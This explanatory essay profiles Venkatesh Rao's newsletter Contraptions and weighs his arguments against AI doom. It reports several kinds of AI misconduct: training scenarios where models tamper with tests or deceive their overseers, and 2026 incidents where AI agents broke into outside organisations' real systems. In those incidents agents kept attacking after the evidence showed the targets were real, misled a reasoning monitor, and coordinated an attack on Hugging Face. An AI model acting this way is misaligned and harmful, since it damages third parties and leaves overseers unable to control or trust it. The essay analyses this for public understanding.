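# Venkatesh Rao's Newsletter Contraptions (formerly Ribbonfarm Studio) and Its Case Against AI Doom

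## Who is Venkatesh Rao, and how did Ribbonfarm Studio become Contraptions?

Venkatesh Rao is an essayist and management consultant who writes *Contraptions*, a weekly newsletter on Substack. From 2021 to 2024 it was called *Ribbonfarm Studio*, after Ribbonfarm, the blog that made his reputation. Since 2022 Rao has used it to argue against AI doom, the view that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. He thinks this fear rests on confused ideas about minds, and that the real risks of AI are ordinary engineering risks. In 2026 he went further and argued that the AI safety movement had itself become a problem.

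Rao received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2003. The biography on the Berggruen Institute's *Venkatesh Rao* page, from his 2019–20 fellowship there, gives his field as systems and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine or process on its intended course. Thinking Digital's conference biography, *Venkatesh Rao*, gives it as aerospace engineering. Both may well be right, since control is a standard branch of aerospace engineering. He has worked for himself as a writer and consultant since 2011, and his clients have included Tesla and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Therrien's *Interview with Venkatesh Rao* describes him as an executive coach to the people who run the companies he theorises about.

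### Ribbonfarm

Rao started Ribbonfarm in July 2007 and stopped adding to it in November 2024. It carried long essays on technology, organisations, decision-making and culture. The best known is probably "The Gervais Principle", a series that analyses office life through the television comedy *The Office*. Rao puts the blog's total at 1,133 posts, though in *Ribbonfarm Resurrected* he counted 1,116, of which he wrote 875. Sarah Perry, for several years his regular co-writer, contributed 45, and the rest of some 60 contributors wrote the remaining 196. Writers other than Rao produced about a fifth of the posts but, by his reckoning, four of the ten most viral.

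For some years Ribbonfarm was also a social scene. In 2011 Rao drove across the United States to promote *Tempo*, his book on time and decision-making, and began to meet his readers, who also started meeting each other. These meetings led to a gathering called Refactor Camp and two busy Facebook groups. Rao let the scene wind down after the last camp in 2019, mostly because he had run out of social energy.

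Rao announced the blog's retirement in Ribbonfarm (2024) on 10 October 2024, and set 13 November, his fiftieth birthday, as the last day for new posts. Among several reasons, the general one was that the age of blogs had ended. Blogs had depended on free distribution, first through RSS feeds and then through Twitter, and he thought cheap venture capital had paid for it while interest rates were low. When rates rose, readers and writers withdrew into private chat groups and newsletters, a part of the internet Rao had named the "cozyweb" in 2019. In 2026 he rebuilt Ribbonfarm as a read-only archive. Its "curator" is a chatbot that answers from the old posts, his books of the period and his Twitter archive.

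### Three names for one newsletter

Rao launched the newsletter in 2015 as *Breaking Smart*, a companion to a set of essays on Andreessen's slogan that software is eating the world. He moved it to Substack in 2019 and began charging for part of it in 2020. That year he also released ten episodes of a *Breaking Smart* podcast, monologues with numbered transcripts. In his year-end roundup in *Ribbonfarm Studio*, he reported just over 10,000 subscribers, including just over 500 who paid.

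The newsletter first changed its name in June 2021. Rao explained in *Upcoming Changes* that it had outgrown technology as a subject, and that running two brands was a nuisance for him and confused new readers. He decided to put it under the blog's name, drop the podcast, which he did not enjoy making, and publish rougher drafts. The next issue, *Welcome to Ribbonfarm Studio*, adopted the new name. Rao's later accounts wrongly date the start of *Ribbonfarm Studio* to 2019 or 2020; both announcements appear under 2021 in his archive's *Sitemap*.

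A month before that change, Rao had closed a second newsletter, *The Art of Gig*, about working as an independent consultant. He launched it in 2019 at $5 a month, after his Twitter followers narrowly chose a subscription newsletter over a video course in a poll. He had been consulting for eight years and was about to take most of a year off for the Berggruen fellowship, so it seemed to him a good time to write down what he had learned. About two thirds of the issues were essays, and the rest were absurdist fiction about consultants, set in a world he named the Yakverse. In November 2022 he published the essays as a two-volume book. In Ribbonfarm's *The Art of Gig Books* (2022), he thanked the newsletter's roughly 4,000 readers for the weekly validation he said he needed to write at book length. The project also led to the Yak Collective, an online group of independent workers who run study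 groups and have tried to build a rover.

Rao used *Ribbonfarm Studio* mainly to write several books at once, in public. He would start with a few loose essays on a theme, notice that they belonged together, and then give them a home page and a planned arc. The oldest of these serials was *The Clockless Clock*, a book about how people experience time. *The Great Weirding* was a history of the years 2016 to 2020, and *After Westphalia* covered about nine centuries of political order, half of them in the future. Rao (2022) reported in *State of the Studio 2022* that 33 of his 48 issues that year belonged to a series. He finished one series that year, a seven-part one on management in the cryptocurrency world, which he wrote in seven weeks. He added nothing to *The Great Weirding* that year and had added nothing to *After Westphalia* since 2020.

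His writing on AI developed within this system, which helps explain its form. "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", a 2021 essay, was a research note for chapter 10 of the book about time. The series *Mediocre Computing*, his attempt at a single theory of AI, crypto, robotics and the metaverse, had only two proper parts by the end of 2022, plus ten older essays that Rao added later. It contains no single finished statement of his position, so readers have to piece it together from essays that he wrote for other purposes and sometimes left unfinished.

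Retiring the blog led Rao to rename the newsletter a second time. His Substack page was still titled *Ribbonfarm Studio* in July 2024. The notice of the change, published as *Ribbonfarm Studio Contraptions*, is undated, but he wrote it "a couple of weeks" after retiring the blog. That suggests late October 2024, and the newsletter's current About page also gives October 2024. His stated reason, which did not involve AI, was that the newsletter had never fitted under either of its parent projects and deserved its own name. He took the name from "Contraption Theory", an essay he had published that September, because he thought it described what the newsletter had always been about. By contraptions he means improvised, slightly wobbly machines, and he includes political systems and philosophies as well as gadgets.

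*Contraptions* has "tens of thousands of subscribers", according to the Substack blurb that accompanies Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (2026). Rao stopped charging for access in late 2025, though readers can still pay. The newsletter covers a wide range of subjects. In early 2026 he was writing about the emotional expressions of robots and running a book club on the making of the modern world, but by the autumn much of the newsletter was about AI. Seven of the twelve posts he published between 5 September and 16 November 2026 have AI in the title or subtitle. The two that readers liked most, by far, were "Cognitive Mercantilism", on what he calls AI panic, and "EA Safety", on the AI safety movement.

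He also writes with AI. From early 2025 he labelled his AI-assisted essays and kept them in a separate section, Sloptraptions. On 5 September 2026 he dropped the labels and declared the newsletter "fully AI-native", so readers should assume some AI involvement in everything after that date, including "EA Safety". Rao says he stands behind the results as he always has, "shiftily, inconsistently, and unreliably". He is only partly joking, since on the same page he describes his lifelong habit as making up speculative theories on "questionable assumptions, flimsy evidence", and defends it by saying it has often enough given people something entertaining to think about. It is fair to enjoy the essays in that spirit, but when they make claims about whether a technology could kill everyone, their assumptions and evidence need checking like anybody else's.

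### Friends with footnotes

Rao has known many of the people he argues with about AI for years. They belong to the rationalist community, a network of writers and institutions that did much to popularise worry about AI. It began on two blogs: Overcoming Bias, started in 2006 and written at first by the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and LessWrong, which Yudkowsky set up in 2009. Its members wanted to think better by studying how human minds go wrong. Yudkowsky wanted above all to save the world from a hostile AI, according to *Rational Magic*, a 2023 account of the movement and its offshoots in The New Atlantis. A related movement, effective altruism, tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its members came to rank AI among the most pressing problems.

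Ribbonfarm started at about the same time as Overcoming Bias, and Rao (2026) recalls in *EA Safety* that their readerships overlapped from the beginning. He names Jacob Falkovich and David Manheim among the rationalists who wrote for him. The front page of the Ribbonfarm archive lists a 2016 essay by Manheim on why measurement is hard.

In September 2014 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was among the most popular in the community, drew the network as a fantasy map in *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. Blogs became cities, sized by their traffic where he knew it and by "wild guess" where he did not. Rao remembers finding Ribbonfarm in a corner with the tag "postrationalist". His memory seems right, since one reader at the time joked about an airship hovering over the map's border between rationalism and postrationalism, and a LessWrong commenter years later recalled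 seeing the Ribbonfarm scene on it, near the philosopher-blogger David Chapman. Rao is too modest when he calls his own maps of the blog world "mostly inconsequential personal amusement", because Slate Star Codex later placed Alexander's map in the same tradition as one of them, the "Greater Ribbonfarm Cultural Region".

Postrationalist beliefs are harder to define, and the people who used the label enjoyed the confusion. The pseudonymous eigenrobot opens *A Postrationalist Syllabus* by claiming that postrationalism has never existed, then gives a reading list for it. More seriously, he writes that postrationalists wanted to broaden rationality, not reject it, by including ritual, tradition and intuition, which people may have good reasons to keep even when they cannot state those reasons. His example is Perry's "What Is Ritual?", a 2015 Ribbonfarm essay, and he ranks Perry, not Rao, as the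 movement's most important writer.

An account from inside the rationalist world supports Rao's story and corrects the label. *Postrationality*, an oral history posted on LessWrong, records the recollections of a speaker named Gordon, who belonged to a Berkeley reading circle around 2014 and 2015. He and his friends had noticed that people who took rationality courses did not seem to get much better at living. They concluded that people also needed practice at integrating ideas into their lives, and looked for ways to do this in books on tennis, improvised theatre and adult development. They also read Ribbonfarm, where they met a larger crowd with similar interests who had never been rationalists and had come to the same place "from a different direction". Gordon concedes that his memory of this history is patchy, and a commenter reminded him that Alexander's map and several postrationalist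 blogs existed before his circle got going.

*The New Atlantis* gives the usual description of postrationalists as disillusioned ex-rationalists. That fits many of Ribbonfarm's readers but not its founder, Rao, who never joined the rationalist community. He had his own blog, and it attracted people who had become disillusioned with rationalism.

He calls his friends in that community "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks they have at least as much integrity as he does, but he doesn't share their basic ideas and feels no duty to defend their ideas or behaviour. The footnotes are these disagreements, which everyone politely avoids raising. Rao says he kept to this arrangement for most of two decades, apart from some friendly mockery on both sides. He broke with it in "EA Safety", published on 17 September 2026. He now treats effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and the parts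 of the AI industry they shaped as one thing, the "EA formation", which he thinks has grown too powerful to leave unchecked.

### What the doomers fear

The fear of AI doom begins with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks, including planning, persuasion, scientific research and running a company. An AI that only beats everyone at chess, or even at proving theorems, does not qualify.

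Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The problem arises because engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training roughly means rewarding the behaviour they want and hoping the system learns the right lesson. Suppose a company rewards a programming system whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward. The company cannot tell from the score alone which of these the system has learned.

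People who believe in AI doom, often called doomers, combine these two ideas. They argue that if somebody builds a superintelligence before anybody has solved alignment, it will probably pursue something its makers did not intend. Sooner or later, people will be in its way or using resources it could use. Because it will be better than they are at planning and persuasion, they will not be able to stop it or switch it off. Critics can dispute this argument at several points. Perhaps the faults will show up early, while engineers can still fix them, as faults in aircraft and bridges usually do. Perhaps an AI need not have dangerous goals. Rao started with a third objection, that "superintelligence" may not describe anything definite enough to fear.

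The AI systems that set off the current argument are large language models, or LLMs. An LLM learns from a very large amount of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adjusting itself to make the right continuation more likely. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions. An LLM that can also run programs, browse the web and send messages is called an agent, and it can carry out a long task with little supervision. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought LLMs to the general public, on 30 November 2022, and Rao published "The Dawn of Mediocre Computing" three days later.

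## Why does Rao call special fears of AI nonsense, and does the argument hold?

Rao made his fullest case against AI doom in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from late summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The systems attracting attention then were OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL-E 2. Rao explains that he kept telling people their fears of AI were nonsense and then walking away, so he decided to write down at least a skeleton of the argument. He compares those fears to a fear of ghosts or of hell. He also promises to read them as generously as he can, and for much of the essay he grants his opponents claims he doesn't believe.

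### Ordinary fears and special ones

Rao accepts that AI poses plenty of risks. Drones may kill more efficiently than missiles, a program may misread X-rays, and trading algorithms may lose billions. He says these problems are hard but not new in kind, and groups them with collapsing bridges, chemical pollution and nuclear weapons as normal engineering risks that people can handle with normal risk management.

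Nuclear weapons are an odd item on that list, since Rao writes that they "can end the world". An ordinary risk, in his sense, can evidently be enormous, so someone could accept his label for AI and still think AI might kill everyone. Rao denies that AI calls for a new category of fear, or that alignment needs its own discipline.

Rao traces the special fears to hyperanthropomorphism, his word for crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people see, and poorly define, in themselves. He calls these pseudo-traits, and his examples are sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He thinks the words refer to something real, but so vaguely that arguments built on them mean nothing, even when they read smoothly. He compares the pseudo-traits to the dragons on old sea charts. A sailor who packs spells against dragons is unprepared for storms and sharks,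 and his dragon spear would work on a shark only by luck.

Rao exempts philosophers who use such words carefully and criticizes informal talk, which he estimates makes up about 90% of popular discussion. Informal talk is easier to refute, but refuting it leaves open whether the other 10% contains a better argument. Rao still concludes that there are no good reasons for any exotic fear of AI, which rules out arguments from that 10% too.

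### A salamander and a bus schedule

Rao argues that a special fear of AI could make sense if two conditions held. First, there would have to be something it is like to be the AI. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what being a bat is like for the bat, rather than for a person pretending to be one. Rao calls this property "SIILTBness", which roughly means experience. Second, the AI's experience would have to be enhanced, giving it a better grasp of reality than people have in at least one respect. Rao complains that doomers argue endlessly about the enhancement without ever establishing that AI has experience.

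To see whether a computer could have experience at all, he imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, until the whole brain is silicon. For comparison, he imagines a second robot salamander with the same sort of brain, built all at once. Perhaps neither robot has any experience, and the procedure slowly killed the animal. Perhaps the converted salamander has experience and its twin, which behaves the same way, has none. Or perhaps the twin has it too. Rao finds none of these answers satisfactory. He can't think of a good reason why experience must vanish along the way, or why it can't, so he allows that a computer might have it. (He is assuming here, for the sake of argument, that computation can produce a mind. He doesn't actually believe it can.)

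Rao uses a salamander because he thinks experience has little or nothing to do with how intelligent a creature is. That seems right, but if a dim animal can have experience, perhaps a brilliant machine can lack it, and we would still have the machine's intelligence to worry about. Rao later rules this out by stipulating that a trait like intelligence has to belong to "an entity that there is something it is like to be". His whole case depends on this stipulation, but he never argues for it.

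Rao uses a bus schedule to answer people who measure superintelligence by extending a trend. They argue that if a person thinks two moves ahead in a game and a program thinks thirty ahead, the program is more intelligent, and a program far enough along the same line is a superintelligence. By that standard, Rao says, a printed bus schedule thinks 1,000 moves ahead, and if you can't memorise it, it is smarter than you. The comparison works against counting moves as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't address the ability to win. One LessWrong reader pointed out that when roadworks cause a diversion on Monday, the schedule is wrong and cannot correct itself. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program Rao has in mind, responds to whatever its opponent does. Rao's point that Go is a closed world is stronger, because a program that wins at Go has shown little about how it would do in politics or war.

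### Why text from the internet was not supposed to be enough

Rao then argues that the AI systems of 2022 could not have experience, because of what they learned from. A baby starts with what the psychologist William James called a blooming, buzzing confusion and gradually sorts it into itself and everything else. It can do this because there is a real world around it, with near and far things that change in regular ways as the baby moves. Rao holds that having a world in this sense is the same as having experience.

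GPT-3 had no such start, because it learned from the scraped internet, which Rao describes as a junk-heap of recorded sensations and text that, taken together, isn't about anything in the way a baby's visual field is about the world. He concludes that a model trained on it can't build up a world, and that there is nothing it is like to be that model. A superintelligent GPT makes no more sense to him than the superintelligent shade of blue in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. At best, the model might have a kind of dream, with some sense of time from the order of its training data, but no space and no body. He admits that this could make it dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is dangerous, but he still considers it less than a normal agent.

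The premise about the junk-heap looks like the weakest in the essay. People wrote most of that text about particular things, such as trains, illnesses, one another and how to fix a printer. A system that gets very good at predicting the text has to learn a good deal about those things. Finding out how much it learns, and whether that is enough to act on, takes experiments, but Rao tried to settle the question by reasoning alone.

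Rao does describe a way around the obstacle. Developers could give an AI a location, a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, and a body that it tries to protect or extend, or they could structure its training some other way so that the data forms a coherent world. He even allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero. If somebody made such a system "super" and it then became hostile or indifferent to people, there might be an alignment problem distinct from ordinary engineering. He thinks getting that far is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

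### What readers on LessWrong asked him

Readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the essay within days, and several didn't see why the danger would depend on experience. They feared systems that effectively pursue the wrong goal. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a 2022 LessWrong reply, illustrates this fear with two accounts of how training could go wrong.

In the first account, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company trains a model on many difficult tasks and rewards it when people like the results. This encourages the model to plan far ahead and to form an accurate picture of the people rewarding it. That picture helps the model please them and would equally help it deceive them. The second account, by Richard Ngo, has three phases. The model first comes to aim at outcomes that tend to earn reward. It then learns enough about its own situation to collect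 the reward while aiming at something else. Finally, it becomes too capable for people to supervise. Neither account requires the model to have consciousness or any of Rao's other pseudo-traits. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* concedes that in 2022 such failures could be seen only in early form in toy settings, if at all.

A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's link to *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* goes further and makes an argument that does not assume agency either. Evolution has no mind, yet by trying huge numbers of variants and keeping what works, it occasionally produces a virus that disrupts civilisation. The commenter then imagines an unlimited computer that tries every possible robot design and picks the one whose effects come closest to some target. This search would select for, among other effects, persuading people to build the robot. No real computer could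 search on that scale, so a real system needs intelligence, which the commenter defines as finding good answers with less searching and less evidence. This definition is fairly precise and does not draw on human psychology. The commenter also concedes that viruses are unlikely to kill everybody because they need living hosts.

A LessWrong commenter raised the most useful challenge by accepting Rao's concession. Even if a powerful AI needs a body, as Rao says, people can build robots. The commenter asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to.

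Rao answered in the comments under his essay, mostly with the last of these. He thought the whole path unlikely, though he granted that "never" is a long time. He said an AI that did get a body and a world would automatically have properties that brought it within normal engineering, so aligning it would be at best like "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes Covid. He didn't say what those properties were. His main reason was that computing power doesn't convert into power over the world at a steady rate. An agent with a hundred times as much computation as a person is not a hundred times as effective, because reality is difficult in ways that thinking can't shortcut. He suspected that returns level off and that humans are already near the top, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

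This argument is better than the one about experience because it concerns what an AI could do. Diminishing returns are plausible in many fields, but there is much less reason to guess that humans are near the ceiling, since food and the size of the birth canal limit human brains but not data centres. One critic in the thread also thought that Rao had picked the wrong advantage. The critic argued that ordinary people can't take over a government mainly because recruiting accomplices is slow and tends to end in arrest, while a program that can copy itself doesn't need to recruit. Rao replied that everything the critic had described was well within normal engineering, compared the dispute to one between creationists and evolutionists, and proposed to let history judge.

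By then the argument was mostly about the word "normal". *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* points out that Rao's examples have little in common. Bridges tend to fall down one at a time, and engineers study each collapse and build the next bridge differently. None of his examples involves software that tries to deceive its users. According to the reply, trading algorithms come closest to AI because they are opaque and connected to one another, and the people running them have reasons to dodge the rules. The reply also suggests that the first serious AI failure would probably leave nobody in a position to learn from it. The same is true of nuclear war, which is on Rao's list, as the reply partly concedes. So Rao can keep the label "normal", but it doesn't justify the usual reassurance that engineers will learn from their mistakes.

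### The thermostat

Rao's own example of a thermostat is the best counterexample to his argument. He says that when he sets his thermostat to 68°F, he has aligned the intentions of a very simple intelligence with his own. He means this as mockery of the alignment problem. But Rao, who has a doctorate in control, also says seriously that a controller tracking a set temperature has a kind of intentionality simple enough not to be nonsense. Nobody thinks a thermostat has experiences, so a thing without experience can have a goal in a clear sense. It can also pursue that goal badly, as a thermostat does when it is wired backwards and heats a house that is already too hot.

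Rao replies that thermostats are beside the point. He accuses doomers of using "intention" in its clear sense for thermostats, then applying it to inscrutable god-like minds as if it meant the same thing. A cheap chip does arithmetic better than any person, and he readily calls that simple intelligence. But he says nobody has shown that "general" intelligence is a coherent extension of it, with a "generality" knob that somebody could turn until the machine becomes able and willing to kill people in some very special way.

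This demand was Rao's strongest point, and it was reasonable in 2022. A definition partly answers it. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* quotes Ngo, who defines a general AI as one that reasons, remembers and plans at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, such as running a company or writing software. Generality then means breadth, which anyone can check by giving the system more kinds of tasks, so no magic threshold is necessary. The definition doesn't show that a broad system would be dangerous, though, and no AI system came near to meeting it in 2022.

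### The break-ins of 2026

Developers now train GPT-3's successors further by setting them tasks and rewarding the results, and these models can work as agents for many hours. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It described three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the real computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout of its own nine days earlier. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and published a longer assessment.

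In the tests, a model had to retrieve a secret from a practice target. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access to the real internet. The models were also running without the released versions' security safeguards, which is standard for such tests. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, and it still believes they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. The incidents support Rao's argument because they look like ordinary engineering failures.

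By September, however, Anthropic had decided that the behaviour was misaligned. Its first account had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, chiefly that everything around them was simulated. Researchers then reran the most serious case from various points, editing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the same model, shown each piece of evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. A different model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going.

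The setup error doesn't explain everything, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions.

One finding is a particular problem for the comparison with bridges. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. Bridge inspectors also miss cracks, but cracks don't produce arguments that mislead them. Rao could answer that computer security has always dealt with people who lie. Those people are usually attacking the product, though, whereas in this case the deception came from the product itself. Anthropic does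 not call this a new kind of misalignment, and had seen milder forms of the same faults before.

None of these findings depended on whether there is something it is like to be Claude, because the researchers changed the evidence and watched what the model did. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, probably no computer will ever meet Rao's first condition, but the break-ins would still have happened.

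The agents also pose a problem for Rao's claim about training data. He can say that internet text alone didn't produce them, since they also learned by acting on tasks and seeing what happened, which is a bit like the structured training he allowed for. If so, getting from his junk-heap to a system that breaks into companies took only a few years and no robot body. Such a system is still far from a superintelligence, so he hasn't lost his bet on ghosts yet. But he said a model would need experience before its goals were worth discussing, and models turned out not to need it.

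### Walter Mitty among the agents

Rao responded to OpenAI's incident on 31 August 2026 with "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses", from the AI-assisted section of his newsletter. Drawing on an investigation by METR, which tests AI systems, he reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents divided up the work and shared discoveries, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but help the others. They also came to share a false theory that the test's scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and they organised a great deal of work around it.

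In James Thurber's 1939 story, Walter Mitty drives past a hospital and imagines he is a great surgeon. Rao thinks the agents fantasised in a similar way when they formed their theory about the scoring, and that commentators then fantasised about the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote the episode up as the rise and fall of civilisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw in it what the rationalists had always predicted, and Rao objects that Mowshowitz counted even the agents' mistake about the scoring as a sign of sophisticated reasoning. If the agents' right and wrong guesses both count as support for the rationalists' predictions, the episode doesn't really test those predictions.

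Rao is almost as hard on the people who saw only bad security. He agrees that every weakness the agents used was of a familiar type, but compares their behaviour to ants' trails, which are more than the familiar chemicals they are made of. He concludes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and, to some degree, organised themselves, though nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own. He suggests fixing all of OpenAI's security mistakes, giving a large group of agents a safe shared message board, and seeing whether they organise again. If they do, he argues, bad security explains how the agents escaped but not why they organised.

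This way of arguing is much better than the one he used in 2022, and the two don't fit together well. Rao now asks what the agents did and what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. He mentions experience mainly to warn analysts against reading it into the transcripts. His critics on LessWrong had wanted him to discuss planning without first asking whether there is something it is like to be the planner, and he now does so at length. The old essay was half right about one thing, because these agents did act on a fantasy about their situation, like the stranger with the brick, but they were far more competent than he had expected.

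Rao's point about goals is correct, but it offers limited comfort. The usual argument for AI doom requires only a machine that pursues whatever goal it was given by means nobody approved, and that is too capable for people to stop. The agents of 2026 pursued test scores by means nobody had approved, but people did stop them.

### Who forecast better?

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks people should spend less time on such arguments and look at who has been right. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he agreed with the sceptics for years before he checked their predictions. He cites the engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed 26 forecasts by the critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Bregman contrasts Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would be doing tasks on the web and hundreds of millions of people would be talking regularly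 to chatbots. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and, in 2030, kills most of humanity. Critics dismissed it as science fiction. Bregman reports that by November 2026 the world was five months ahead of its timeline. METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

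Bregman compares one of the worst sceptics with one of the best forecasters on the other side, so the contrast is sharper than a fair sample would give. Zitron is also a poor stand-in for Rao, who never called AI a hoax and has been enthusiastic about it throughout. As recently as October 2026, Rao compared "AI panic" to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism, which was not a bubble.

Even so, some of the criticism applies to Rao. His claim that training on internet data could not fuel "super" agent-like behaviour "of any sort" was a forecast, even if it came with a philosophical argument. Bregman notes that OpenAI has since published more than 700 papers solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Kokotajlo's good record on the pace of AI is a reason to take him seriously about what comes next, but a weaker one than Bregman suggests, because predicting how capable a system will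 become differs from predicting what it will do to people.

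## What does Rao think AI is, if not a mind on its way to superintelligence?

Rao has given several accounts of what AI systems are. Each describes something more ordinary than a mind, such as stored experience or a basket of common knowledge. He wrote them over five years, while the systems were changing quickly, and the accounts don't always agree.

### Time instead of intelligence

In *Superhistory Redux* (2021), Rao dates the earliest, "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", to 11 May 2021. He starts from a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which he summarises as showing that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. He takes this to mean that the intelligence in a modern AI system is mostly in the data it was trained on. So he proposes measuring such systems in years of experience, and renames AI "Artificial Time".

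People can't accumulate experience in this way. Someone who reads Rao's essay gets his conclusions but not the years of reading behind them, and two people can't pool their raw memories. Machines can pool their raw data, as when a self-driving system learns from what thousands of cars have recorded. Training a model takes enormous computers, but the finished model often runs on a cheap device, so a person can use centuries of experience for very little money.

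Rao's example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger than Anand, but he had grown up practising against chess programs. Rao suggests that this made him effectively 200 years old, and that whoever unseats him will be 2,000. Rao admits that he made these numbers up. He also guesses, just as loosely, that all of human history contains only tens of thousands of years of distinct experience, because most people live much the same life as their neighbours.

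This is a good way to think about how an AI can know so much, but it doesn't replace the concept of intelligence. Two chess players can play the same number of games and reach very different levels of skill, and most people would call the difference talent or intelligence. Rao partly recognizes this when he remarks that a person with 20 years of experience may have had the same year 20 times. How much a system learns from each year still matters, and he has no separate name for it.

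The idea also isn't very reassuring. A general with 10,000 years' experience of war would be a frightening opponent even if he were no cleverer than other generals. Rao mostly imagines a human using the extra experience and becoming wiser, but the AI agents of 2026 use it without waiting for a human.

Rao also expected AI to surpass what people could teach it. AlphaGo Zero had become better at Go by ignoring human games and playing against itself, and he thought somebody would soon do the same for hiring. He calls *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* his attempt at "chemistry, not alchemy", by which he means studying what the machines do while setting aside the quasi-religious hopes that had inspired some of their builders.

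### What "mediocre" means

Rao had distrusted the idea of a race between human and machine minds for some time. In Ribbonfarm's *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre* (2018), he argued that people would survive among AIs by being more mediocre than them, and that mediocrity was its own trait rather than a low score on some other trait. He applied the idea to machines in the series *Mediocre Computing*.

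The opening essay, "The Dawn of Mediocre Computing" (3 December 2022), covered AI and crypto, which Rao saw as two halves of one thing. For example, AI can fake a video, and cryptography can verify a real one. The next essay added robotics and the metaverse.

Rao calls a system "mediocre" if it works well enough to survive indefinitely in a world too open-ended for anyone to master, and he doesn't mean it as an insult. Unlike a chess game, a blockchain has to keep running and a robot never reaches a final position. *Computing as an Infinite Game* argues that the sensible aim in such conditions is to continue the game rather than win it, and that people have always worked to that standard. This seems right about robots, but the standard sets no upper limit on ability. Evolution also keeps whatever is good enough to survive, and it produced humans, who came to dominate other large animals.

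In *The Mediocre Computing Trilemma* (2023), Rao claims that a system can have only two of three properties: forgivability, unguessability and permissionlessness. Crypto depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and its users must assume that any data they don't lock up is public. AI companies take public data without permission and expect to be forgiven later because the results are so valuable. Crypto therefore seems to give up forgivability, since a payment sent to the wrong address is usually lost, and AI gives up unguessability. Rao thinks the choice determines whether individuals or groups end up stronger. The trilemma has little bearing on AI doom, though it may be useful for thinking about privacy and copyright.

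In *Courage in Computing* (2023), Rao contrasts mediocre computing with two philosophies he considers wishful. Accelerationists want the world to be more exciting than it can be, and believers in alignment want it to be safer than it can be, which he calls "Luddism rebottled". He says good engineers accept that some things will fail or explode. They carefully carry out boring checks so that they take risks only where the risk is worthwhile, and a missile doesn't blow up on the launch pad. An alignment researcher could agree with nearly all of this. A missile that chooses its own target is worse than one that explodes early, and it is fairly ordinary to want to prevent that.

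The series appears to have stopped there, in March 2023, after five main essays. A few months earlier Rao had called it his "most contrarian uphill battle" and said the case would look better over the ten years to 2032. Later in 2023 he began comparing AI to a camera rather than an engine. That theory also had a gap, since *A Camera, Not an Engine II* concedes that AI agents look more like engines at first sight.

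### Persons made of text

The most interesting essay in the series is *Text is All You Need*, which Rao wrote in February 2023 after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known as Sydney, could come across as a manipulative teenager or a paranoid wreck, depending on how people pushed it. Rao noticed that this alarmed people more than a computer beating the world's best Go player had. A machine could now hold banal opinions and agonise about its relationships, as billions of people do, whereas very few people build their identity on being the best at Go.

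Rao concluded that text is enough to make a person. Under his narrow definition, something is a person if another person treats it as one without pretending and feels treated as a person in return. The definition is circular, but Rao needs only one agreed person to start from. The volleyball in *Cast Away* doesn't qualify because Tom Hanks's character is pretending and could stop, whereas Rao thinks some of Sydney's users couldn't stop treating it as a person.

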